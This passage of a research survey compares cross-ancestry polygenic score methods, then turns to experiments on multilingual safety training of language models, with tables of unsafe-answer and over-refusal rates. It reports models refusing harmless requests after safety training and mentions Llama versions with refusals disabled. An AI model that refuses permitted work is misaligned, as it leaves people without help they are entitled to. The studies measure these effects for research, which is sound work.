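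| Variant | *z* in Europeans | Probability | *z* in Africans | Probability | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 43% | 4.0 | 97% | 99% |
| B | 6.0 | 43% | 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| C | 5.8 | 13% | 3.0 | 3% | 0.9% |

The formula gives A, B and C relative weights of 1, 1 and 0.31 in Europeans, and 1, 0.002 and 0.03 in Africans. Multiplying each variant's two weights gives 1, 0.002 and 0.009, and dividing each product by their total gives the last column. The 90% credible set contains all three variants with the European data alone, but contains only A with both cohorts.

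Adding more Europeans could not have separated A from B, because the two variants' *z*-scores would have risen together. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, point out that two perfectly correlated variants should each get a 50% probability of being causal, regardless of sample size. The African cohort in the example is smaller, as its lower *z*-scores suggest, but it helps because the correlations between variants are different in that cohort.

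Multiplying the weights assumes that the same variant is causal in both populations, which fails if the variant exists in only one of them. For example, a variant in the gene *PCSK9* affects LDL cholesterol and occurs mainly in people of African ancestry. *Systematic benchmarking of multi-ancestry fine-mapping under variant heterogeneity and LD mismatch* (Chen, Paschou and Gao, 2026) compared nine fine-mapping methods, mostly on simulated data. Methods that analysed the populations jointly were better at finding shared causal variants. But they usually keep only variants present in every population, so they can miss a population-specific causal variant and assign its probability to a neighbouring variant. Fine-mapping each population separately and then combining the results worked better for population-specific variants.

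### How much fine-mapping can find

Wu and colleagues fine-mapped 48 traits, nearly all with UK Biobank data from people of European ancestry. They found 2,868 variants with a probability above 90% of being causal, and 22,803 credible sets with an average of 8.7 variants each. They estimate that these captured only 0.75% of all common causal variants but accounted for 17.4% of the heritability from common variants, because variants with large effects are the easiest to find.

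With 2 million participants, confidently identified causal variants are expected to capture about 54% of the genetic signal on average. Reaching 50% would take about 1 million people for blood cell traits and about 5 million for cognitive traits. A score that used only these variants would therefore leave out most of the genetic signal for now.

Across six traits, the variants found to have a higher probability of being causal in Europeans tended to keep more of their predictive accuracy in other ancestries, which supports the idea behind fine-mapping.

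### Weighting scores towards likely causal variants

Because fine-mapping finds so few causal variants, a practical score still has to include many tags. PolyPred, a method from Weissbrod, Kanai and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging fine-mapping and multipopulation training data to improve cross-population polygenic risk scores*, mixes two estimates of each variant's effect. *Assessing polygenic risk score models for applications in populations* gives the formula, which in words is

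weight of a variant = *a* × effect from fine-mapping + *b* × effect from an ordinary prediction method

An extended version, PolyPred+, also uses training data from the target population. Across 23 traits in East Asian participants of the UK Biobank, Weissbrod and colleagues found that PolyPred+ with British and Japanese data was 24% more accurate than the ordinary method and 12% more accurate than PolyPred. PolyPred was therefore about 11% more accurate than the ordinary method (1.24 / 1.12 ≈ 1.11), so fine-mapping and the Japanese data contributed about equally.

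*Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents SBayesRC, a method that estimates the effects of about 7 million variants at once. It uses 96 annotations, which are facts about each variant, such as whether it changes a protein or lies in a stretch of DNA that has barely changed across mammals. The annotations influence both the probability that a variant has an effect and the likely size of that effect. They can also help distinguish between variants that always occur together, which correlations cannot do. If only one of two such variants changes a protein, it is the better candidate for the causal variant.

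SBayesRC, trained on data from Europeans, predicted traits more accurately in other ancestry groups than an older version that used about 1 million variants and no annotations. Averaged over 17 traits, accuracy was 16.0% higher for people of South Asian ancestry, 22.6% higher for East Asian ancestry and 33.7% higher for African ancestry.

Among Europeans, adding both the extra variants and the annotations improved accuracy by 14.2%, compared with 3.2% for the annotations alone and 2.8% for the variants alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when a causal variant is missing from the data, a tag picks up its effect but has different annotations, which can mislead the method.

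Because accuracy also improved for Europeans, the gap between ancestries narrowed less than one would infer from the other figures. Accuracy relative to Europeans rose by a factor of about 1.17 (1.337 ÷ 1.142) for African ancestry but only about 1.02 for South Asian ancestry, so nearly all of the South Asian gain also occurred in Europeans.

### Carrying information from a large cohort to a small one

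PRS-CSx, a widely used transfer method, estimates a separate effect for each variant in each population. It assumes that a variant that matters in one population is likely to matter in the others:

effect of variant *j* in population *k* ~ Normal(0, (*σ*ₖ² ÷ *n*ₖ) × *φ* × *ψ*ⱼ)

This is a normal distribution centred on zero, with the variance shown. Here *n*ₖ is the number of people in the cohort, and *σ*ₖ² is the variance from non-genetic causes. A small *φ* pulls all the effects towards zero, and a small *ψ*ⱼ does the same for one variant.

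The populations share *ψ*ⱼ. If the European data suggest that a variant matters, *ψ*ⱼ grows, and the method allows a larger effect in the African data too. The African effect can still differ in size or even direction. PRS-CSx then builds one score per population and combines them:

final score = *w*₁ × European score + *w*₂ × African score

Researchers choose *w*₁ and *w*₂ by fitting this sum to a small sample from the target population, whose DNA and traits they have measured.

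BridgePRS carries over the effect sizes themselves. Hoggart, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *BridgePRS leverages shared genetic effects across ancestries*, describe a model with two stages. For a region with a single variant, it reduces to

*E* = *v*₁*e*₁ ÷ (*v*₁ + *λ*)

*B* = (*τ*(*v*₁ + *λ*)*E* + *v*₂*e*₂) ÷ (*τ*(*v*₁ + *λ*) + *v*₂)

- *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the effects estimated in the European and target cohorts.
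- *v*₁ and *v*₂ measure how much people differ at the variant in each population, and equal 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a variant of frequency *p*.
- *λ* pulls the European estimate towards zero, to allow for noise.
- *τ* sets how much the European estimate counts in the target population.
- *E* is the adjusted European effect and *B* is the final effect for the target population.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in Europeans and 0.1 in the target population, so *v*₁ is 0.5 and *v*₂ is 0.18. The estimated effect is 0.36 cm per copy in the European study and 0.10 cm in the target study. With *λ* at 0.1, *E* is 0.5 × 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.30 cm. With *τ* at 1, *B* is (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.18 × 0.10) ÷ (0.6 + 0.18), or about 0.25 cm. Raising *τ* to 5 increases *B* to about 0.29 cm, closer to the European value.

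Real genomic regions contain many correlated variants, so matrices of their variances and correlations replace *v*₁ and *v*₂. BridgePRS spreads the effect over these variants instead of choosing one tag variant, so it depends less on finding the causal variant.

The method computes scores using ten values of *τ* and several rules for which regions to include, then combines the scores using a sample from the target population. It also builds a score from the target data alone, in case an important variant is too rare in Europeans for their data to be useful. The final score is a weighted mixture of the European-informed score, the target-only score and a model that combines both.

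Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning by utilizing genetic similarity*, borrowed an idea from machine learning. In transfer learning, a model uses what it learned from one dataset to learn faster from a related one. Their method, transPGS, assumes that

effect in the target population = *ω* × European effect + *δ*

The factor *ω* measures how well European effects carry over in general and is the same for every variant, while the correction *δ* differs by variant. If the European effect is 0.30 cm, *ω* is 0.6 and *δ* is −0.05 cm, the target effect is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.13 cm.

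### Where BridgePRS and PRS-CSx each do better

PRS-CSx strongly shrinks small effects, which concentrates the score on relatively few variants, much as fine-mapping does. This works well when the data are good enough to identify the right variants, but otherwise BridgePRS performs better.

Hoggart and colleagues simulated traits with cohorts of 80,000 Europeans and 20,000 people of African or East Asian ancestry. BridgePRS predicted traits better than PRS-CSx for African ancestry when 5% or 10% of variants were causal, so that each had a small effect. PRS-CSx did better when only 1% were causal, the trait was highly heritable and the data included the causal variants. Halving the cohorts improved BridgePRS's performance relative to PRS-CSx.

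The pattern was similar for real traits. For African ancestry, BridgePRS explained a median of 3.1% of the variance in the UK Biobank, compared with 2.5% for PRS-CSx. In Bio*Me*, a biobank in New York, the figures were 4.4% and 2.7%. For South Asian ancestry, the methods did not differ significantly. For East Asian ancestry, PRS-CSx did somewhat better, though the difference could be due to chance. The East Asian training data came from Japanese studies of 90,000 to 160,000 people, far more than the UK Biobank could provide for the other two groups.

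The Japanese studies also reported effects on a different scale, and converting them may have put BridgePRS at a disadvantage. PRS-CSx avoids this problem because it doesn't share effect sizes between populations. Hoggart and colleagues recommend trying both methods, which is sensible because the results varied so much by trait.

### A simple method does as well

The developers of BridgePRS also ran that comparison. Pain (2025) independently tested other methods in *Leveraging global genetics resources to enhance polygenic prediction across ancestrally diverse populations*, using ten traits and association studies with a median of about 297,000 Europeans, 147,000 Japanese and 13,000 Ugandans. The test participants came from the UK Biobank.

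The simple alternative was to build a score from each study separately, with no shared prior, and take a weighted sum of the scores. On average, PRS-CSx was no more accurate than this approach applied to its single-population predecessor, PRS-CS. X-Wing, a more elaborate transfer method, did worst for African ancestry and about as well as the others for East Asian ancestry. It took about 14 hours to process two studies, compared with 46 minutes for a simple combination of scores from a method called LDpred2.

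Combining studies still improved prediction. The LDpred2 combination's correlation with the traits was 21.8% higher than a single-population score's in people of African ancestry, and 14.0% higher in people of East Asian ancestry. These gains correspond to roughly 48% and 30% more variance explained.

Pain did not test BridgePRS, which needs individual-level data to produce its scores, so the comparison does not independently check that method's advantage for African ancestry. Pain also gave every method the same set of roughly 1.2 million variants, which removed much of SBayesRC's advantage. When Zheng and colleagues ran SBayesRC with 7 million variants and only European training data, it outperformed PRS-CSx trained on both European and African-ancestry data. The choice of variants and annotations can therefore matter more than how a method shares information between populations.

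### Results for transPGS

Zhu and colleagues tested transPGS on seven quantitative traits in the UK Biobank, with roughly 7,000 participants of African ancestry and 1,400 Chinese participants. *R*² was on average 19.7% higher in the African-ancestry group and 38.6% higher in the Chinese group than with a polygenic score fitted only to the target population.

These *R*² values include non-genetic factors, so they don't show how well the genetic score predicts by itself. For HDL cholesterol in the African-ancestry group, non-genetic factors alone explained 16.6% of the variance. Adding the target-only score raised this to 16.9%, and transPGS raised it to 19.2%. The genetic score's contribution grew from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, a large relative improvement in a weak score.

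The Chinese results are less certain because each test used only 260 to 300 people. For coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes and asthma, transPGS improved AUC by less than 1% on average in every group. A version of transPGS that needs only published association results also gained less on the quantitative traits, with improvements of 7.5% in the African-ancestry group and 14.9% in the Chinese group.

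### Adding rare variants

These methods mainly use common variants. Williams and colleagues developed RICE, which adds variants with a frequency below 1%. Most rare variants occur in too few people for researchers to estimate their effects individually. RICE therefore groups rare variants in the same gene that are likely to act similarly, and calculates a combined score for each group. People with different rare variants in a gene can then contribute to the same estimate.

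RICE, trained on 155,611 All of Us participants of African, American and European ancestry, explained an average of 1.7% more variance than the best existing method for each trait and ancestry. This is a relative increase, so 10% of variance explained would become about 10.2%. Some gains were much larger, such as 18.5% for total cholesterol in participants of African ancestry. Including rare variants improved prediction most for blood fats and height, and made no detectable difference for body mass index.

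The All of Us scores also predicted traits in the UK Biobank. A one-standard-deviation rise in the common-variant score was associated with an average trait increase of 0.241 standard deviations in All of Us and 0.247 in the UK Biobank. For the rare-variant score, the increases were 0.059 and 0.053. Squaring these figures suggests that the common-variant score explains roughly 6% of the variance in a trait and the rare-variant score roughly 0.3%.

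Rare variants can affect the few people who carry them more than these averages suggest, but the evidence that rare-variant scores can identify those people is modest. In a separate UK Biobank analysis, 6.3% of people in the top tenth for HDL cholesterol had a high rare-variant score without a high common-variant score, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

Another gene-based method predicts how active each gene is and builds the score from those predictions instead of from single variants. Liang, Pividori and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic transcriptome risk scores (PTRS) can improve portability of polygenic risk scores*, found that such scores were less accurate overall but kept more of their accuracy in people of African ancestry. They may therefore be more useful as an addition to ordinary scores than as a replacement.

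### How much of the gap these methods close

The table applies two of the gains above to the average relative accuracies that Alemu and colleagues found across 52 traits. "Causal weighting" uses the SBayesRC results, adjusted for the improvement among Europeans. "Combined studies" uses Pain's LDpred2 results. Combining studies raised correlations among Europeans by less than 1%, so nearly all of the gain in other groups narrows the gap.

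| Ancestry | Starting relative accuracy | With causal weighting | With combined studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| East Asian | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.51 | 0.52 | – |

By this estimate, causal weighting closes about 5% of the gap for African ancestry, and combining studies closes about 15%. These figures are rough because traits and methods differ between studies. The East Asian figure for combined studies may be too high, since Zheng and colleagues found that PRS-CSx with Japanese data explained only 17.4% more variance than their European baseline.

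The two approaches can be combined. In the same East Asian test, SBayesRC improved on the baseline by 15.9% with European data alone and by 32.9% with the Japanese data added. Even so, no method here comes close to giving people of African ancestry the accuracy Europeans get.

### What the methods still need

Combining studies requires an association study in the target population, and most methods also need a separate sample to choose the weights. Researchers can sometimes do without it. Pain estimated the weights from published association results, and using individual-level data improved accuracy by only a further 5.2% for African ancestry and 0.5% for East Asian ancestry. The difference for African ancestry fell to 2.3% when a larger American study replaced the Ugandan one.

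Methods that work from published results also need a reference panel, a sample of people whose DNA shows how variants correlate in the population. These panels are skewed too. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* used SBayesRC with panels of 347,800 people of European ancestry, 7,006 of African ancestry and 2,252 of East Asian ancestry, and defaulted to the European panel when no panel matched.

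A method can lose accuracy or fail when the ancestry of its reference panel doesn't match that of the association results. In a simulation, Zheng and colleagues paired European association results with an African-ancestry panel. SBayesRC kept about 70% of its accuracy, while two other methods failed to reach a stable answer. But the panel doesn't have to come from the same cohort as the association results. Hoggart and colleagues lost very little accuracy when they replaced the correct panels with UK Biobank panels of the same broad ancestry.

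Finally, the populations must share enough causal effects for the larger cohort to be informative. In one simulation by Zhu and colleagues, adding European data improved accuracy by 25.6% when *ω* was 0.9 but by only 0.3% when it was 0.1. The added cohort must also have enough people. When they used African-ancestry data to help predict traits in East Asians, or the reverse, transPGS did poorly, partly because both cohorts were too small to provide much information.

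## Training experiments on which languages safety data should cover

Geneticists who want a more diverse cohort have to recruit people, whereas AI developers can translate or generate text. Developers can therefore train copies of one model on different mixtures of languages and compare the results. Few teams have done this, and the mixtures they compare usually differ in size as well as language.

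### Four mixtures of European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to changing a cohort's composition. They started from 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusals. This kept earlier safety training from masking the effect of the new data. On average, the altered models gave unsafe answers to 59% and 68% of harmful requests, respectively.

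The team then trained both models on preference pairs from their dataset, RefusEU, in four mixtures of languages. The high-resource group was English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers in the lower-resource group, measured on 1,400 new harmful requests per language.

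| Training languages | Examples | 70B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 9.06% | 3.29% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 5.18% | 3.85% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.77% | 5.98% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.86% | 2.89% |

The larger model answered more safely when its safety data covered more languages. After English-only training, 19.8% of its answers in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak were unsafe, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. The standard release of the same model averages 4.4% in the lower-resource group, so English-only training produced a less safe model than the one already available.

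The smaller model did worst when trained on the mixture of all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that this mixture gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures show that only for the larger one.

The mixtures also differ in size by a factor of up to 12. Each run went through its data three times, so the 12-language run had 12 times as many training steps as the English one. Some or all of the larger model's improvement could come from the extra training. A cleaner test would compare training on 2,889 English examples with training on 2,889 examples divided among the 12 languages, about 240 each.

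The 12-language mixture and the mixture without English are the closest in size. Adding English cut the larger model's rate from 2.86% to 0.77% but roughly doubled the smaller model's, from 2.89% to 5.98%. The team reports one run per mixture, so chance differences between runs may explain part of these changes.

The smaller model's results are also harder to interpret because it often replied in the wrong language. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it is of little use to someone who reads only Slovak. After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the language of the request only 47% of the time for the lower-resource group and 23% of the time for Slovak. The larger model almost always used the right language.

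In RefusEU, the preferred reply is always a refusal and the data contains no harmless requests, so nothing in the training discourages a model from refusing everything. The team did not measure over-refusal, but they did test the models on some ordinary writing tasks, such as rephrasing a text. The larger model's correctness score in the lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 after training on all 12 languages, though poorer writing could explain the drop as easily as refusals.

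When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a RefusEU-trained version of Llama on the MultiJail prompts, it gave almost no unsafe answers in any of the ten languages. Eight of those languages, including Bengali and Swahili, do not appear in RefusEU. MultiJail contains no harmless prompts, so the result could mean either that the safety training transferred remarkably well or that the model refuses harmless requests too.

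### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on each language separately, always with 2,889 examples, so the amount of data can't explain differences between languages. The table gives the unsafe-answer rate in the training language and the average over the other 11.

| Training language | Same language | Other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
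| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Training on English data worked better than training on data in the language being tested for seven of the 11 non-English languages. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. English data worked worse for German, French, Czech and Slovenian.

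This is very different from the result for height, where an African-ancestry cohort outperformed a European one 14 times its size. One likely reason is that Llama knows English far better than Latvian and can learn more from each English example. Data quality also varied. A researcher who read machine translations of 100 samples per language judged the "rejected" reply dangerous in 93 of the English samples but only 63 of the Latvian ones. Many Latvian pairs therefore contrasted two fairly safe replies. But the count for French was also 63, and French data transferred almost as well as English.

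The team concludes that safety carries over more easily between related languages, and the results for some pairs fit this. The rate was 1.9% in Portuguese after Spanish training and 2.1% in Spanish after Portuguese training, in each case the lowest outside the training language. Training on English data still gave lower rates in both languages, at about 0.4%.

The two Baltic languages fit the conclusion less well. After training on data in Latvian, the closest living relative of Lithuanian, the rate in Lithuanian was 18.0%, compared with 3.4% after training on English data and 6.1% after French. Only Portuguese data led to a higher rate. A developer who wants a safer model in Lithuanian may therefore gain more from data in a distant language that the model handles well than from data in a close relative that it handles badly.

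### Templates with harmless twins

Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp to supply the harmless requests and local detail that RefusEU lacks. Safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the team removed the harmful part of each prompt before translating it.

A model finds the few words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with a labelled slot. An invented example is "How do I join [banned organisation] without my family finding out?" The template is harmless by itself, so the model will translate it. A second model checks the translation, and the first corrects any faulty passages. The slot can then take three kinds of filling:

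- a generic harmful one, such as "a terrorist group"
- a harmless one, such as "a choir", which gives the prompt a harmless twin
- a local one, such as a group banned in a country where people speak the language

The local fillings come from "cultural cards", machine-written lists of groups, events, institutions and public figures for each language. A judging model rejects fillings that don't suit the sentence or that swap victim and perpetrator. This process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million in 44 languages.

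Several open models went through two stages of training. In the first, they imitated good answers, and harmless requests carried more weight in the safety data than harmful ones. In the second, they learned from preference pairs made from their own answers. For Apertus-8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests. Few pairs came from harmful requests because the model had already stopped giving unsafe answers to most of them.

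The table gives average rates over many languages on the test derived from HarmBench, the established English test behind the team's 60-language survey.

| Model | Measure | Before | After imitation | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Unsafe answers | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
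| | Over-refusal | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unsafe answers | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| | Over-refusal | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Imitation accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe answers but made all three models refuse more harmless requests. Training on the preference pairs reversed this increase completely in Apertus, almost completely in Llama and only partly in Olmo. Olmo's over-refusal in English stayed at about 10% throughout, so its increase was almost entirely in other languages.

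The training had other drawbacks. Llama's score on a standard test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may reflect the quality of the general training data they mixed in. On a separate over-refusal test, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although they judged about a fifth of that test's prompts to be harmful after all.

### Languages left out of the training data

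Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the MSafeTemp training data, and the models improved almost as much in them as in the others. Llama's unsafe-answer rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the untrained ones.

Some omitted languages have close relatives among the trained ones. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian. Basque has no known living relatives, yet Llama's rate in Basque fell from 29.2% to 1.5% and Apertus's from 13.7% to 1.7%. Hausa improved less, with Apertus's rate falling only from 11.1% to 6.9%.

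Including a language in the training data didn't guarantee improvement either. Amharic was included, but Olmo's unsafe-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The low starting rate may again have reflected Olmo's poor Amharic, and the many helpful answers in the training data may have made Olmo more willing or able to reply.

These experiments don't show how many languages a developer needs, because the runs differ in starting model and training stage but all draw on the same mixture of languages. There was no English-only run for comparison, so Llama's improvement in Basque could come from the 44 languages, the harmless twins or more safety training.

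### Bilingual training that did not help

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared safety training in English alone with training in both English and Italian. They trained small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, most of which were less safe in Italian than in English, to imitate safe answers. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Prompt engineering, which changes the written instructions a model receives but not the model itself, was generally effective.

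The result is a reason not to assume that data in the target language will help. It may not apply to larger models or to languages with much less text than Italian.

Small models can also change unpredictably after any further training. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters complied with fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data, except when the data was in Chinese. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful English requests, whichever language the data was in. An experiment on safety data therefore needs a control run on harmless data in the same language. Otherwise, researchers may credit the safety examples with a change that any text in that language would have caused.

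The form of training may matter as much as the language. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to reduce toxic output, such as insults and threats, by training models on English data alone. Training on preference pairs reduced toxicity in English and other languages, but training models to imitate non-toxic English text increased it.

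### Similar representations as a predictor

If safety learned in one language carries over to only some others, developers could save effort by predicting which ones. The best early evidence comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), in which Li, Yong and Bach trained several models on 24,576 English preference pairs to reduce toxicity and tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the average chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

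They also looked for the cause inside mGPT, using English data to identify 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons (the individual units of its network) as sources of toxic text. Turning those neurons down reduced the average toxicity score across all 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This suggests that the model has something like a shared causal variant for toxicity, and English data alone was enough to find it.

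The benefit still varied by language, and was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. To predict it, Li and colleagues measured how similarly the model represents sentences with the same meaning. They took 200 prompts in each language and searched for the English prompt with the most similar representation:

retrieval accuracy = prompts matched to their own English translation ÷ all prompts

If 150 of 200 Spanish prompts lie closest to their own translations, the accuracy is 0.75. Across languages, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity.

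Neplenbroek and colleagues tested a similar measure in other models and found it much less reliable. It had a low to moderate correlation with transfer in Gemma 2 9B, and the relationship was reversed in Aya Expanse. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers some newer support for the general idea. It reports that languages that share more of a model's internal safety pathways with high-resource languages start out safer, and that blocking the shared pathways harms safety more in those languages.

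### Web text, grammar and script

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared several predictors of how much toxicity fell in each of up to 17 languages. The best predictor was a language's share of Common Crawl. In every model except the two from the Aya family, toxicity fell more in languages with more web text, with absolute correlations of 0.4 to 0.6. The exception makes sense because Aya's developers deliberately trained it on 23 languages, so web share is a poor guide to its training data.

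Similarity to English in grammar, language family or geography did not correlate significantly with transfer. With so few languages, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. But the result agrees with the refusal rates in Chinese and Sinhala, which also suggested that how little text a language has matters more than its distance from English.

Scarce text could weaken safety in two ways. A model may learn too little of a language in pretraining to recognise harm in it, or it may see too few safety examples in that language later. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) treats these as separate hypotheses and calls for experiments that vary the amounts of pretraining text and safety examples independently. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results give some support to the first hypothesis, because the correlation with web text was stronger in base models, which have been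 through pretraining but not the later stages that usually include safety training.

In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute transfer to similar scripts as well as to a language's share of pretraining text. They trained four models to imitate 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time, then measured toxicity in other languages. The table gives their results for Aya Expanse, whose average toxicity score was 23.1 before training.

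| Training language | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

The table gives their explanation little support. English shares a script with Spanish and German and has more pretraining text than either, yet training on it slightly increased toxicity. Beniwal and colleagues also report that Indo-European languages transfer better than others, but Hindi is Indo-European and did worst. Training models to imitate non-toxic text also backfired for Neplenbroek and colleagues, so the results in the table may reflect an unreliable training method more than differences between the languages.

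None of these predictors is as useful for languages as genetic distance is for groups of people. A developer could use a language's share of web text to decide which languages to test first. Using it to choose training languages would be riskier, because the toxicity studies measure how models continue offensive text, and refusing a request may depend on different features.

### Diverse cohorts and translated data

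In genetics, the case for diverse cohorts is that they provide information that adding more Europeans can't. In safety training, English data carries over much better, at least to languages the model knows well, so an example in the target language isn't automatically worth many English ones. The strongest evidence for covering more languages comes from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but there the extra languages came with extra data. No study here varies the number of examples in two languages independently, so nobody can yet calculate an exchange rate like the one for height.

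Developers have less need than genetics funders to know how much data from one group can substitute for data from another, because adding a language is far cheaper than adding a population to a cohort. Once Neuwinger and colleagues had built their pipeline, they could produce thousands of prompts in another language without recruiting anyone. Broad coverage is therefore a sensible default for a large model, provided the data includes harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones and the developer checks for over-refusal in each language.

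The size of such a dataset can be misleading, however. MSafeTemp's 1.8 million training and test prompts come from 2,500 English prompts, with an average of more than 700 variants of each. Repeated use of the UK Biobank similarly inflates participant counts in genomics.

Translated data also keeps the original writers' assumptions about harm, because a translated prompt can only describe a harm that someone has already written about in the source language. Genomic data differs in this respect, since a genome from Lagos contains variants that Europeans lack whether or not researchers knew to look for them. RefusEU avoids direct translation by generating new requests in each language, but its categories come from an existing list of 14 hazards and its starting examples come from Polish.

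MSafeTemp's local fillings address only part of this problem. The judging model accepted a local filling for just 28% of the training templates, and the rest of the request still originated in English. Each prompt also keeps the harm category of the English original, even though a local name can make a request more serious. Only AI models checked the cultural cards, except in a few languages that the team used to develop the method. Fluent speakers later rated a sample of prompts in 11 languages at 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but they could judge only what the pipeline had produced. Developers would have to ask speakers to write their own prompts to find harms that the pipeline missed, which is slower and more expensive, much like recruiting a new cohort.

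## Training methods that carry safety from one language to others

Translated answers are often poor in languages with little text, and a model trained on them can learn their mistakes. Several teams have therefore changed the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that a model's behaviour in English guides its behaviour in other languages. These methods still need translated prompts, but some need no new answers.

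### Copying the gap between safe and unsafe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap in log-probability per token between safe and unsafe answers averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer, compared with only 1.05 times in Swahili. The model gave unsafe answers to 9% of the English prompts and 57% of the Swahili ones.

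Training then pulls the gap in each target language towards the gap that the original model had in English for the same prompt:

loss = (*β* × gap in target language − gap in English)²

Here *β* is a scaling factor, and a further term keeps the model's English representations close to their original values. With 100 translated preference pairs per language, the average unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. The best ordinary preference method reached 11.5% on the same data. Scores for general ability changed little or improved. But every language in that test was also in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether safety improves in languages left out of training.

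*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* applies a similar idea to prompts instead of answers. The method measures how far harmful prompts lie from harmless ones in the model's representations, and uses the distance in English as the target for each example in another language. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports unsafe-answer rates near zero, and often exactly zero, in low-resource languages, and strong general performance across languages.

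If the diagnosis is right, this is a better remedy than moving a threshold, because it strengthens the weak signal. But separating harmful prompts further from ordinary harmless ones wouldn't necessarily help with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Rates of zero also need checking, since they could reflect over-refusal.

### The consistency loss

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, train a model to represent a prompt and its translations in the same way. They take the model's activations at the last token of each version, pass them through a small trainable projection, and scale the results to length 1. For a prompt in *m* languages, the loss is

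loss = −log(e^(*σ*₁ ÷ *τ*) ÷ (e^(*σ*₁ ÷ *τ*) + e^(*σ*₂ ÷ *τ*) + … + e^(*σ*ₘ ÷ *τ*)))

The *σ*s are singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, which measure how far the *m* representations spread along perpendicular directions. If all the representations point the same way, only *σ*₁ is above zero. The constant *τ* sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between the singular values.

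With two languages, *σ*₁ is √(1 + *c*) and *σ*₂ is √(1 − *c*), where *c* is the similarity of the two representations, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). The table sets *τ* to 1.

| Similarity | *σ*₁ | *σ*₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 |

The team adds this loss to ordinary safety training in English. The data are 2,835 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe English answer, plus machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. The table shows the average share of safe answers across all ten languages, on new prompts from the same source.

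| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| English preference pairs | 66.4% | 81.5% |
| English answers translated into each language | 70.3% | 71.9% |
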